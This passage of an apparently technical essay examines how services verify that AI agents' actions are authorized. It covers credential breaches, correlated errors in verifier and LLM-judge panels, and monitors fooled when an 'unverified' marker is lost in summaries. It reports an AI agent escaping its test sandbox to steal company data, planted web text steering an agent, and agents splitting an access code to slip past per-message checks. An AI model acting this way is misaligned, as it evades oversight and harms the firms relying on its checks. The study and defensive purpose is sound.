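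Theft is well documented elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how attackers stole tokens that connected Drift, a marketing tool, to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services, then used them to copy data from many organizations. In June 2026, a breach at Klue, which sells software for sales teams, led to unauthorized access to customer data in Salesforce, HubSpot and other connected systems. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) classes it as an OAuth breach. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers have used AI agents to search GitHub for leaked passwords and keys, then break into cloud accounts with the ones that worked. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes.

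These cases support the view that credentials are the weak point, but they don't all support spending more to protect signing keys. In the Salesloft case, the attackers took tokens that the issuers had already signed. Such tokens work for anyone who has them, so locking the issuers' keys in hardware would not have helped. Tying each token to a private key, as in *Agent Authenticator*, would have helped only if the attackers could not take or use that key too.

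### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS sells login and authorization services to software developers, including one for MCP servers, so a theft of its signing keys could have affected many other companies. In October 2026, an intruder got in through a much less important system, which WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes as an internal tool that sales staff used to look up customers.

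The tool was reachable from the Internet, though it should not have been. It also accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant to use only on their own machines. The intruder first got in on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30, with no limit on the number of requests. WorkOS noticed only after the copying had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

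The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from its isolated test environment. A security researcher had been testing it with ARTEX, an open-source program for automated attacks. After WorkOS announced the breach, the researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

WorkOS reports that the incident affected only data from its sales and support systems, including contact details, summaries of sales calls and support conversations, and information about how customers used its products. An outside forensics firm validated these findings. By this account, the intruder never reached the systems that check other companies' users, although a malicious intruder could have used the stolen details to write convincing messages to WorkOS's customers.

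A company's first account of a breach can be too narrow. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) concerns a similar break-in at Okta, another identity company. When Okta re-examined the intruder's actions, it found that the intruder had also downloaded a report containing customers' names and email addresses. The outside review makes WorkOS's account more credible than the company's word alone, but WorkOS published that account just one week after discovering the breach.

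WorkOS could have protected its signing keys very well and still suffered this breach. It had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but the agent found one that the company had not yet moved.

### Reading a biased set of cases

The table compares the cases for which there is enough detail to judge what would have helped.

| Case | What the attacker used | Would better protection of signing keys have stopped it? | Would a better check have stopped it? |
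|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, government and business mail | A copied consumer key | Probably | Yes |
| Storm-0558, personal accounts | The same key | Probably | Only by rejecting an outdated key |
| Entra ID flaw (no known attack) | A genuine token from another account | No | Yes |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen tokens | No | Perhaps, by tying each token to a private key |
| WorkOS | A predictable credential | No | Yes, by rejecting development credentials |

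Faulty checks seem to have caused more of these failures than stolen keys did, and the certificates Fina issued for Cloudflare's address because of a data-entry mistake would add to that count. But these cases are not a random sample of failures. Storm-0558 was discovered because one customer had paid for extra logs and written its own alert. A researcher found the Entra ID flaw while preparing conference talks. An employee noticed the agent at WorkOS because it copied so many records.

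Published cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens, and they probably overstate the share caused by faulty checks. Anyone can look for a missing check without needing permission to enter the operator's systems, and researchers publish what they find even if nobody has exploited it. A thief who copies a verifier's key and signs one false "allow" a month may never be noticed, because each verdict looks genuine.

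The Entra ID flaw is enough on its own to show that a verifier can be unsafe even if its keys are perfectly protected. The personal accounts in the Storm-0558 case show that checking a key's scope doesn't stop a thief who has the right kind of key. Checks also affect how much damage a theft can do. The stolen key should have opened only consumer mail, but it also opened government mail because a check was missing.

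If the hosting provider can make only one improvement, it should probably start with its own checks, because they are easy to test. It can send its ordering system a practice verdict, a verdict meant for another provider, a grant from the wrong customer and a verdict signed with a retired key. The system should refuse all four, even though their signatures are genuine. A similar test of Microsoft's mail service, with a token signed by a consumer key, would have exposed the flaw before Storm-0558 used it.

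The provider cannot test whether someone has copied the verifier's key, but it can limit how long a copy would be useful. When it stores the verifier's public key, it can set a date after which its software will reject that key, even if the verifier has postponed the replacement. If the verifier replaces the key late, genuine renewals will fail, so the provider should warn the verifier several weeks before the date.

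## Do separate verifiers fail separately?

A quorum of verifiers is worth running only if its members seldom make the same mistake on the same request. If the hosting provider requires two of three verifiers to agree, one false "allow" does no harm, but two on the same request renew a contract that nobody authorized. The error rates given earlier for such panels rest on the assumption that one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is false when a single fault makes several verifiers fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

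The same problem affects defenses against intruders. If all three verifiers run the same faulty software, an attacker who finds the fault can quickly compromise them all.

### When a tenth of the errors have a common cause

Suppose again that each of three verifiers wrongly allows 1% of unauthorized requests. This time, a tenth of those errors come from a common cause that makes all three wrong at once, which happens on 0.1% of unauthorized requests. Each verifier's other errors, on 0.9% of requests, are independent. The probability that at least two of the three wrongly allow a request is then about

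0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ = 0.00124, or about 0.12%.

That is four times the rate for independent verifiers, but only an eighth of the rate for a single verifier. Stricter rules and larger panels lose much more of their advantage.

| Rule | False accepts if all errors are independent | False accepts if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
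| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

No voting rule can reduce false accepts below 0.1%, because every verifier allows the requests that make up that 0.1%. Requiring unanimity would reduce false accepts only from 0.12% to 0.10%, and it would still refuse about 5.5% of authorized requests if a tenth of false rejects also had a common cause.

Even a small proportion of shared errors can invalidate a calculation that assumes verifiers fail independently. With 1% error rates and a two-of-three rule, common causes produce more false accepts than coincidence does once they account for about 3% of each verifier's errors. With 0.1% error rates, the threshold drops to about 0.3%. Improving each verifier separately therefore makes shared errors responsible for a larger part of the remaining false accepts.

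### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this question with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same requirements, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

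Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, apply a long list of geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

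The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each input called for 241 results, and the researchers counted a failure if any of them was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave fully correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

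In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting together, so voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, two or more of three would have failed together on about 1.5 inputs in a million instead of the measured 40, and voting would have reduced failures almost 500-fold.

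The experiment probably understates the problem for verifiers in one respect. The researchers had corrected the requirements after an earlier project found ambiguities in them, so they mostly measured programming mistakes. Verifiers that all apply the company's policy will also share any mistake in the policy.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that it measured a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

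Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates, though they conceded that one of the comparisons might be unfair because UCLA may have chosen difficult inputs. They also pointed out that voting compares outputs, and programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for this.

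The best evidence on the dispute comes from a NASA-led project, which produced 20 programs using a method closely related to UCLA's. Its research team included both Knight and one of the UCLA critics, John Kelly (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the project also found that the programs did not fail independently. The average failure rate was 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for three. By the same rough calculation as before, the rate for three is about twice what independence would predict, a much smaller excess than in the students' programs. Better development might have contributed to this, but the NASA programs also failed more often individually, which makes coincident failures more common by chance alone.

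One of the critics' objections applies less to verifiers than to ordinary programs. They complained that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of programs were wrong, even if the programs gave different wrong answers and a voting system could detect the disagreement. A verifier that returns "allow" or "deny" has only one possible wrong answer for any request, so two verifiers that both make a false accept on the same request will always agree.

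### Requests that are hard for everyone

Before the experiment, Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes, for example in handling boundary conditions, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The faults behind the joint failures often looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson write in their reply that this puzzled them until they looked at what each program was computing for the input in question. They refer readers to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) for a model of how different faults cause failures on the same inputs.

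Verifiers that share no components can still fail together when some requests are harder than others. Suppose 90% of unauthorized requests are easy, and each of three verifiers wrongly allows 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they involve a currency conversion or a grant that expires at midnight in another time zone, and each verifier wrongly allows 9.1% of those. Each verifier's average error rate is then 1%. If their errors are independent within each group, at least two of the three will wrongly allow about 2.3% of the hard requests and almost none of the easy ones, or 0.23% overall. That is nearly eight times the 0.03% expected if every request had the same 1% error rate.

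An attacker would send a harder mixture of requests than average. If they sent only hard ones, 2.3% would get past the panel, which is more than the 1% the provider expected from a single verifier. The panel would still help, since one verifier alone would let through 9.1% of those requests.

Different companies, programmers and machines would not remove these errors. The company could remove some by making the requests easier to check, for example by stating the limit in one currency and the expiry time in Coordinated Universal Time.

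### Nine judges with about two votes

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper, and that people are experimenting with many versions again. Researchers who evaluate AI systems increasingly use a similar method, in which they ask a panel of language models to judge an answer and follow the majority. The most detailed recent measurements of shared errors come from these panels.

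The usual summary is the effective number of verifiers, which is how many independent verifiers would give as much information as a given correlated panel. For *k* verifiers it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the effective number is *k*. If the verifiers always err together, *r* is 1 and the effective number is 1, however many there are. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for the fact that the average of correlated answers varies more than the average of independent ones. For a fixed positive *r*, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

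Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each model read two statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the effective number was

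9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

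People often disagree about such statements, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its effective number was 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly increased the correlation.

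### A higher effective number can mean worse verdicts

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less correlation in a panel of ten judges. The average was 0.21, which gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

The ten judges were five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts. They chose the better of two responses, and on average each was right only about 63% of the time. Weak judges make many errors for separate reasons, which lowers the correlation without making the panel more useful.

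The researchers then compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

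The most accurate panel had the lowest effective number. A provider that chose verifiers only for their independence would pick the panel of eleven and get slightly worse verdicts than from three strong judges. But the better choice depends on the task. On a second set of 300 pairs, on safety, the panel of eleven scored 71.3% and the three strong judges scored 68.0%.

The measure can also move in the wrong direction when only some of the judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by changing the answer key on selected pairs. After they changed 20% of the key, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the verdicts with the strongest support were correct.

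The example in which verifiers share a tenth of their errors shows another weakness of the effective number. The correlation there is about 0.1, so the effective number of three verifiers falls only to 2.5, but the false-accept rate is four times as high as it would be if their errors were independent. When errors are rare, the provider should count how often enough verifiers err together to meet the quorum, and treat the effective number as a warning sign.

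### Why accurate models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

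On both leaderboards, pairs of models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, pairs with the same architecture did too. Developers often build several models from the same base or train them on the same data, which would explain the agreement. Two of Meta's models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, and one was apparently an extension of the other's family to handle images.

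Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more alike their errors were, even when the models came from different developers. Their analysis does not establish the cause. Strong models may learn from much of the same text, or from each other's output. They also get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss may be those with one especially plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between frontier models on their main dataset. But they measured difficulty by the errors of small models, and different questions may be hard for frontier models.

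A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to its independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

### Judging an answer and authorizing an action

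A verifier that compares $4,200 with a $5,000 limit follows a fixed rule, so these correlations do not describe its errors. They matter when a company's instructions require judgment. If the company tells its agent to "renew the servers we still need", a verifier might use a language model to decide whether a particular renewal fits. Three verifiers using different models could easily misread the instruction in the same way.

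Even then, the exact figures should not be applied to payment verifiers. The judges in these studies had error rates from less than 5% to more than a third, and even the best of them would make too many mistakes to authorize payments. Nobody was trying to deceive the judges, either. An attacker can test versions of a misleading invoice on several public models and send one that they all accept, so errors may be more correlated during an attack than in a benchmark.

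*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), which proposes a standard record for claims made by agents, includes a closer comparison. In a pilot, three-member panels of language models reviewed 100 correct programs and 100 with planted bugs. One panel called the same model three times with its randomness turned off. The three verdicts were always identical, so the panel had one effective vote. It caught 98% of the bugs but also rejected 51% of the correct programs.

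A panel of three different Anthropic models and a panel of models from three developers each caught 98% of the bugs, but the Anthropic panel rejected only 27% of the correct programs, while the other rejected 47%. This shows that a provider can replace two verifiers with models from other developers and gain almost nothing. It does not show that using several developers is harmful, because the Anthropic panel included larger models, Kadaboina had tuned the prompt for one of them, and some of the supposedly correct programs had real defects.

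### Giving similar judges less weight

If two judges usually make the same mistakes, it seems sensible to give their agreement less weight. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three judges that graded other models' answers to exam questions. A judge got more weight if it was more accurate, and less if it tended to fail on the same questions as the other judges or the model it was grading. Shared failures on easy questions lowered the weight more, because difficulty cannot explain them.

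On 500 questions not used to set the weights, majority voting was right 84.7% of the time and the new method 88.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so almost all of the gain came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Adjusting for dependence added 0.1 percentage points.

Other attempts have been no more encouraging. Kohli found that standard ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues designed two methods for dealing with shared errors and screened them in 11 settings that involved checking facts or code, but neither method met their criteria for usefulness in any setting. Changing the weights on the judges' votes cannot produce the right answer on an item that all the judges get wrong.

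Kuai and colleagues' comparison of judges with the models they grade may be more useful to a hosting provider. They found that judges tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose errors resembled the judges' own. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer as the judge. A verifier that uses the same model as the company's agent may therefore be more likely to approve the agent's mistakes. The provider should ask which model each verifier uses and avoid counting any that use the agent's model toward the quorum.

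### Adding a different kind of check

A panel of language models can also include a check that is not a language model. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs without running them. When the vote was four to three, Shu ran about a fifth of the available tests on the program and replaced one of the majority's votes with the result.

Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the margin is one vote, so the tests were needed only in the 16.2% of cases with that margin. Running them in just those cases raised the panel's accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%.

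The simpler alternatives did better. The tests alone were right 87.60% of the time, and the best single judge 87.16%. Shu therefore recommends the method only to people who have to keep a panel for some other reason, such as a rule that requires verdicts from several suppliers. The tests also had an advantage, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set of tests. Running only some of them could miss a bug but never reject a correct program, whereas most checks on a hosting contract could make both kinds of error.

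The tests were less accurate on the programs that split the panel (81.7%) than on the whole set (87.6%), so some of the same cases may still be hard for a different kind of check. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 occurred when the margin was wider than one vote, and the extra check could not help with those.

The hosting provider could call the company's finance director, on a number it already has, whenever its verifiers split two to one. This would take little effort, because splits should be rare. But a trick that deceives all three verifiers produces a unanimous "allow" and no call. The provider should therefore also call about a random sample of unanimous verdicts and about every order above a certain value.

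### What conventional verifiers share

Verifiers that use no language model can still share dependencies. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Several of the failures described earlier would likewise have affected every verifier on a panel.

| Shared by the verifiers | How one fault could affect all of them | Likely result |
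|---|---|---|
| Software library | It omits a check that every developer assumes it makes, as happened with Microsoft's mail service | False accepts |
| Cloud provider | An outage like Google's in June 2025 stops them all | No verdicts |
| Hardware maker | An attacker forges attestations for its chips, as in the TEE.fail attack | False accepts |
| Data source | An old revocation list still shows a withdrawn grant as valid | False accepts |
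| Policy author | The company types $50,000 instead of $5,000 | False accepts |

Some shared dependencies are easy to miss because they lie one or two suppliers away. Two verifiers may rent from different hosting companies that both store their data with the same cloud provider. Two others may have written their own software but copied the same example from a standard's documentation.

The last two causes are especially hard to remove. Only the company can say what it has authorized and what it has revoked, so every honest verifier has to start from what the company reports. Kadaboina's protocol has a similar limit because it assumes an honest registry of sources. If the registry supplies a false document, every verifier that checks a claim against that document can reach the same wrong conclusion.

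Sharing a component is sometimes the better choice. Suppose three verifiers each use their own signature-checking code, and each version accepts 1% of bad requests. Even if their errors are independent, a panel that requires two approvals out of three will accept about 0.03% of bad requests. If all three instead use one well-tested library that accepts 0.01%, the panel will also accept 0.01%. Separate versions also take more work to write and maintain. It therefore makes sense to share components that experts have tested thoroughly and to use separate versions of those that have been examined less carefully.

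### Finding the shared causes

Engineers of critical hardware use common failure mode analysis to look for single faults that could defeat several backups. A hosting provider could do a simple version in a few days:

1. List everything each verifier needs to reach a verdict, including its libraries, cloud provider, chips, revocation data, policy files, clock and any language model. Ask the verifiers what their own suppliers use.
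2. Mark every item that appears on enough lists to decide the vote. Under a two-of-three rule, that means any item on two lists.
3. For each marked item, work out what the verifiers would answer if it stopped working, went out of date or fell under an attacker's control.
4. Test the answers by switching the item off or feeding it old data in a test system.
5. Replace the item for enough verifiers to break the tie between them, or limit what their verdicts can authorize.

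Suppose verifiers A and B use the same library, B and C use the same cloud provider, and all three read the company's revocation list through the same address. A bug in the library could produce two false accepts, which is enough for a renewal. A cloud outage would leave only A running, so no renewal could go through. Moving B to another library and another cloud provider would fix both problems. All three would still depend on the revocation list, but they could fetch it by different routes and refuse any copy more than ten minutes old.

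Three programmers may misunderstand the same paragraph of a standard, which a list will not show. To look for such errors, the provider can send all three verifiers the same unauthorized requests and record which ones each allows. If each of two verifiers wrongly allows 100 of 10,000 requests, independent errors would overlap on about one request. An overlap of ten would suggest a common cause, or a type of request that is difficult for both, and engineers could start by examining those ten requests. The test set should include plenty of awkward cases, such as limits met exactly, grants about to expire and amounts in other currencies.

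The test becomes less informative as the verifiers improve. If each wrongly allows only one request in 10,000, the same test would produce about one error per verifier, and finding no overlap would be little evidence that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Renewing a hosting contract requires less reliability, but the provider should still set its spending cap as if all three verifiers could be wrong on the same day.

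## Does a valid verdict show that the action was authorized?

Suppose the hosting provider's three verifiers share no fault, their keys are safe, and all three allow a $4,200 renewal. The company may still object that it never wanted the renewal. An "allow" shows only that the request the verifiers received fell within the grant they had on file when they checked. Something may have misled the agent into making the request, the evidence may have been incomplete, or the company may have withdrawn the grant a second later.

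Defenders of verifiers reply that a check can be no more reliable than its inputs, and that whoever supplied false evidence should be held responsible. This assigns blame sensibly, but it does little for a provider that acted on three correct verdicts and now has an unpaid bill. The dispute is mostly about how much of the problem better evidence could solve.

### A request that nobody wanted

The company plans to shut down an old server. Its agent reads a support page where someone has planted a false notice that customers must renew old servers for a year before moving their data. The agent asks the provider to renew the server. The agent's credential is genuine, the price is under the limit, and the request came from the agent, so all three verifiers correctly apply their rules and return "allow".

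Planted text that claims authority should not change a verdict, as with Kodathala's gateway. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling* with teams of AI agents, varying the real policy and false claims of authority separately. Changing the policy had a large effect on which actions went through, while the false claims had very little. But resisting false claims doesn't help with the old server, because the agent does have the authority to renew it.

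A grant that listed the servers to keep would block this renewal, but the company would have to update the list whenever its plans changed. Planted text could still mislead the agent about anything the grant left open, such as the contract's length.

A verifier that checks only part of the activity can also miss a forbidden combination, as with the pairs of actions in Muruaga's tests. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents that hold "12" and "34", the two halves of the access code 1234. Each agent's message passes a check for the code because neither contains all of it. A third agent can then join the halves and send the code to someone who should not have it. In a controlled test, checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. Both methods allowed the same 459 of 480 permitted actions.

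The researchers had designed those pieces to pass the separate checks, so the 413 shows how the failure works but doesn't measure how often it happens. When language models wrote the messages, the researchers reconstructed a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases.

### How "unverified" gets lost

Evidence can also deteriorate inside the company without any attacker. Suppose an employee tells a planning agent that the finance director has approved a renewal. The planning agent passes the claim on with a note that nobody has checked it. A second agent summarizes the message, a third stores a shorter version, and a language model reads that version and decides whether the renewal is authorized. If the note is lost along the way but the approval is kept, the unchecked claim looks like a settled fact. The company may then send a properly signed request, and the provider's verifiers will have no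 sign that anything is wrong.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this verification-status laundering and measures how much it changes decisions. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as approving a $9,800 invoice with no matching purchase order. The monitor, the model that makes the final decision, should approve these only if somebody has verified the authorization. Another 16 actions were routine, and the monitor should approve them even without that verification.

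Eleven language models acted as monitors. Each saw every action under four conditions:

- **No claim:** the request alone.
- **Marked claim:** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized."
- **Bare claim:** "This action is authorized."
- **Verified claim:** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized."

The table shows how often the monitors approved the risky actions. For the nine open-weight models, the figure is the average probability the model gave to "approve". For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, Hu asked about each action five times, and the figure is the share of answers that were approvals.

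| Monitor | No claim | Marked claim | Bare claim | Verified claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
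| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the marker raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models then approved actions with the bare claim at nearly the same rate as actions with a verified one. Six of the other models already approved at least 65% of the risky actions with the marker present, so removing it made less difference. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rose from 4% with no claim to 99% with a claim that carried an explicit warning.

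The largest increase is somewhat less dramatic when compared with the first column. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when nobody had claimed anything, so most of its rise from 9% to 98% was a return to that rate. Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer example of a model relying on the claim, since the bare claim raised its approval rate from 24% to 60%.

The bare claim also leaves out who made it. To test the effect of naming the source alone, Hu labelled the claim only as "requester-reported". Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% of the risky actions with that label, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%. So naming the source doesn't reliably substitute for stating that nobody has checked the claim.

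### From summary to decision

Hu next tested whether ordinary agents lose the marker in practice. Five models summarized messages that contained a marked claim, and two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged 60 of the summaries. They rated 10% to 13% as having lost the warning entirely, or up to 17% when summaries that only weakened it were included. Nearly all the complete losses came from the smallest summarizer, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

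Memory notes lost the warning much more often. Across five models, the rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. None of Llama-3.1-8B's 12 summaries had completely lost the warning, so a model can be reliable when writing summaries but very unreliable when writing memory notes.

Finally, Hu connected a summarizer, a memory model and a monitor. With the marker intact, the three monitors tested approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions. After the messages had passed through the other two models, the monitors approved 57% to 81%. However, they had judged poorly even with the marker intact, because it also led them to reject 47% to 100% of the safe actions. Afterwards, they rejected none of the safe actions.

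A better summarizer helped only a little. Llama-3.1-8B kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, but the two monitors in that test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The model's summaries often stated the authorization first and put the warning in a separate sentence at the end.

These results come from a small set of actions written for the study, and most of the monitors were small models. Hu did not test a leading model as a monitor, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what a well-funded company would see. On two sets of harmful and unsafe requests written by other researchers, removing the word "unverified" while still naming a supervisor as the source raised average approval by 7 and 11 percentage points. Those increases are much smaller than the largest in the table but would still matter to a company that handles thousands of requests.

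### Telling the monitor to be careful

Hu tested a possible remedy by telling six open-weight monitors to count an authorization only if somebody had verified it. The instruction removed the effect of losing the marker for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began rejecting many safe requests, even when they carried a verified claim.

The instruction is unreliable because the monitor still has to infer from the text whether a claim was verified. Without the "verified" label, the sentence "this action is authorized" looks the same whether or not anyone checked. A strict monitor can reject every unlabeled claim, but it will then also reject genuine approvals that lost their label. And if the word "verified" is enough to gain approval, planted text can include it.

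Hu instead recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data, which the monitor reads directly. A record might have separate fields for the claim, its source and whether anyone has verified it. Hu did not build such a system, but one experiment shows why it would have to avoid relying on a model's summary for the status. When the status was in a labelled field in JSON, a common data format, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries preserved it only 10% of the time, compared with 100% when it was in ordinary prose. Qwen2.5-7B's summaries preserved it at least 85% of the time when it was in the field, but at most 25% when it was in prose.

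The field therefore has to bypass the language models. Ordinary software can copy it from one step to the next while the models rewrite the rest of the message. The company's software could mark every approval "unverified" and change the mark only after finding the director's signature. The field would then be as reliable as the software and the signature check, whatever the summaries contained.

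### When the company keeps the log

Suppose the company and the provider disagree about the bill, and the company produces a log that contains no renewal request from its agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit that relies on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Even a signed and chained log may omit some of the agent's actions.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how to test such a log against records that other systems keep. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before anyone looks at the records, Zhao fixes the policy version, the emails and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A person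 must approve the grant before the email is sent, and the grant must specify the recipient and a hash of the attachment.

The auditor then compares the agent's log with the authorization server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries:

| Email | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | A grant, a request and a delivery that all match | Complied with the policy |
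| Second | A delivery to a press address and a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant | Violated the policy, if the list of grants is complete |
| Third | No grant, but the server's log for that hour is missing | Undecidable |

A single violation contradicts the firm's claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the records cover every relevant email and that each email complied. In the hosting dispute, the provider's order records could likewise show a renewal missing from the company's log.

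Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent never holds the service's signing key, so an attacker who controlled the agent could not forge a receipt or remove one from the log.

Figuera acknowledges that the method produces no record of a service the agent never contacted, and that services could collude with the agent's operator and currently have no reason to issue receipts. The provider's receipt is good evidence for a company that suspects its own agent. It is weaker evidence against a company that suspects the provider of inventing orders, because the provider has an interest in that dispute.

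A verifier can at least disclose where the records came from. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the word "verified" always come with the name of the checker, the source of the evidence, how separate the checker is from the agent, and the rule for ending the check. A provider that received "verified against the company's own log" would know to ask for more evidence before accepting a large order.

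### Valid documents that do not belong together

Another problem is that records from several sources can each be genuine and current without together showing that the action was authorized. Suppose the finance director approves a renewal under version 7 of the provider's terms. The provider then issues version 8, and she approves the renewal again but later withdraws the second approval. Her first approval is still in effect, but it doesn't cover a renewal under version 8.

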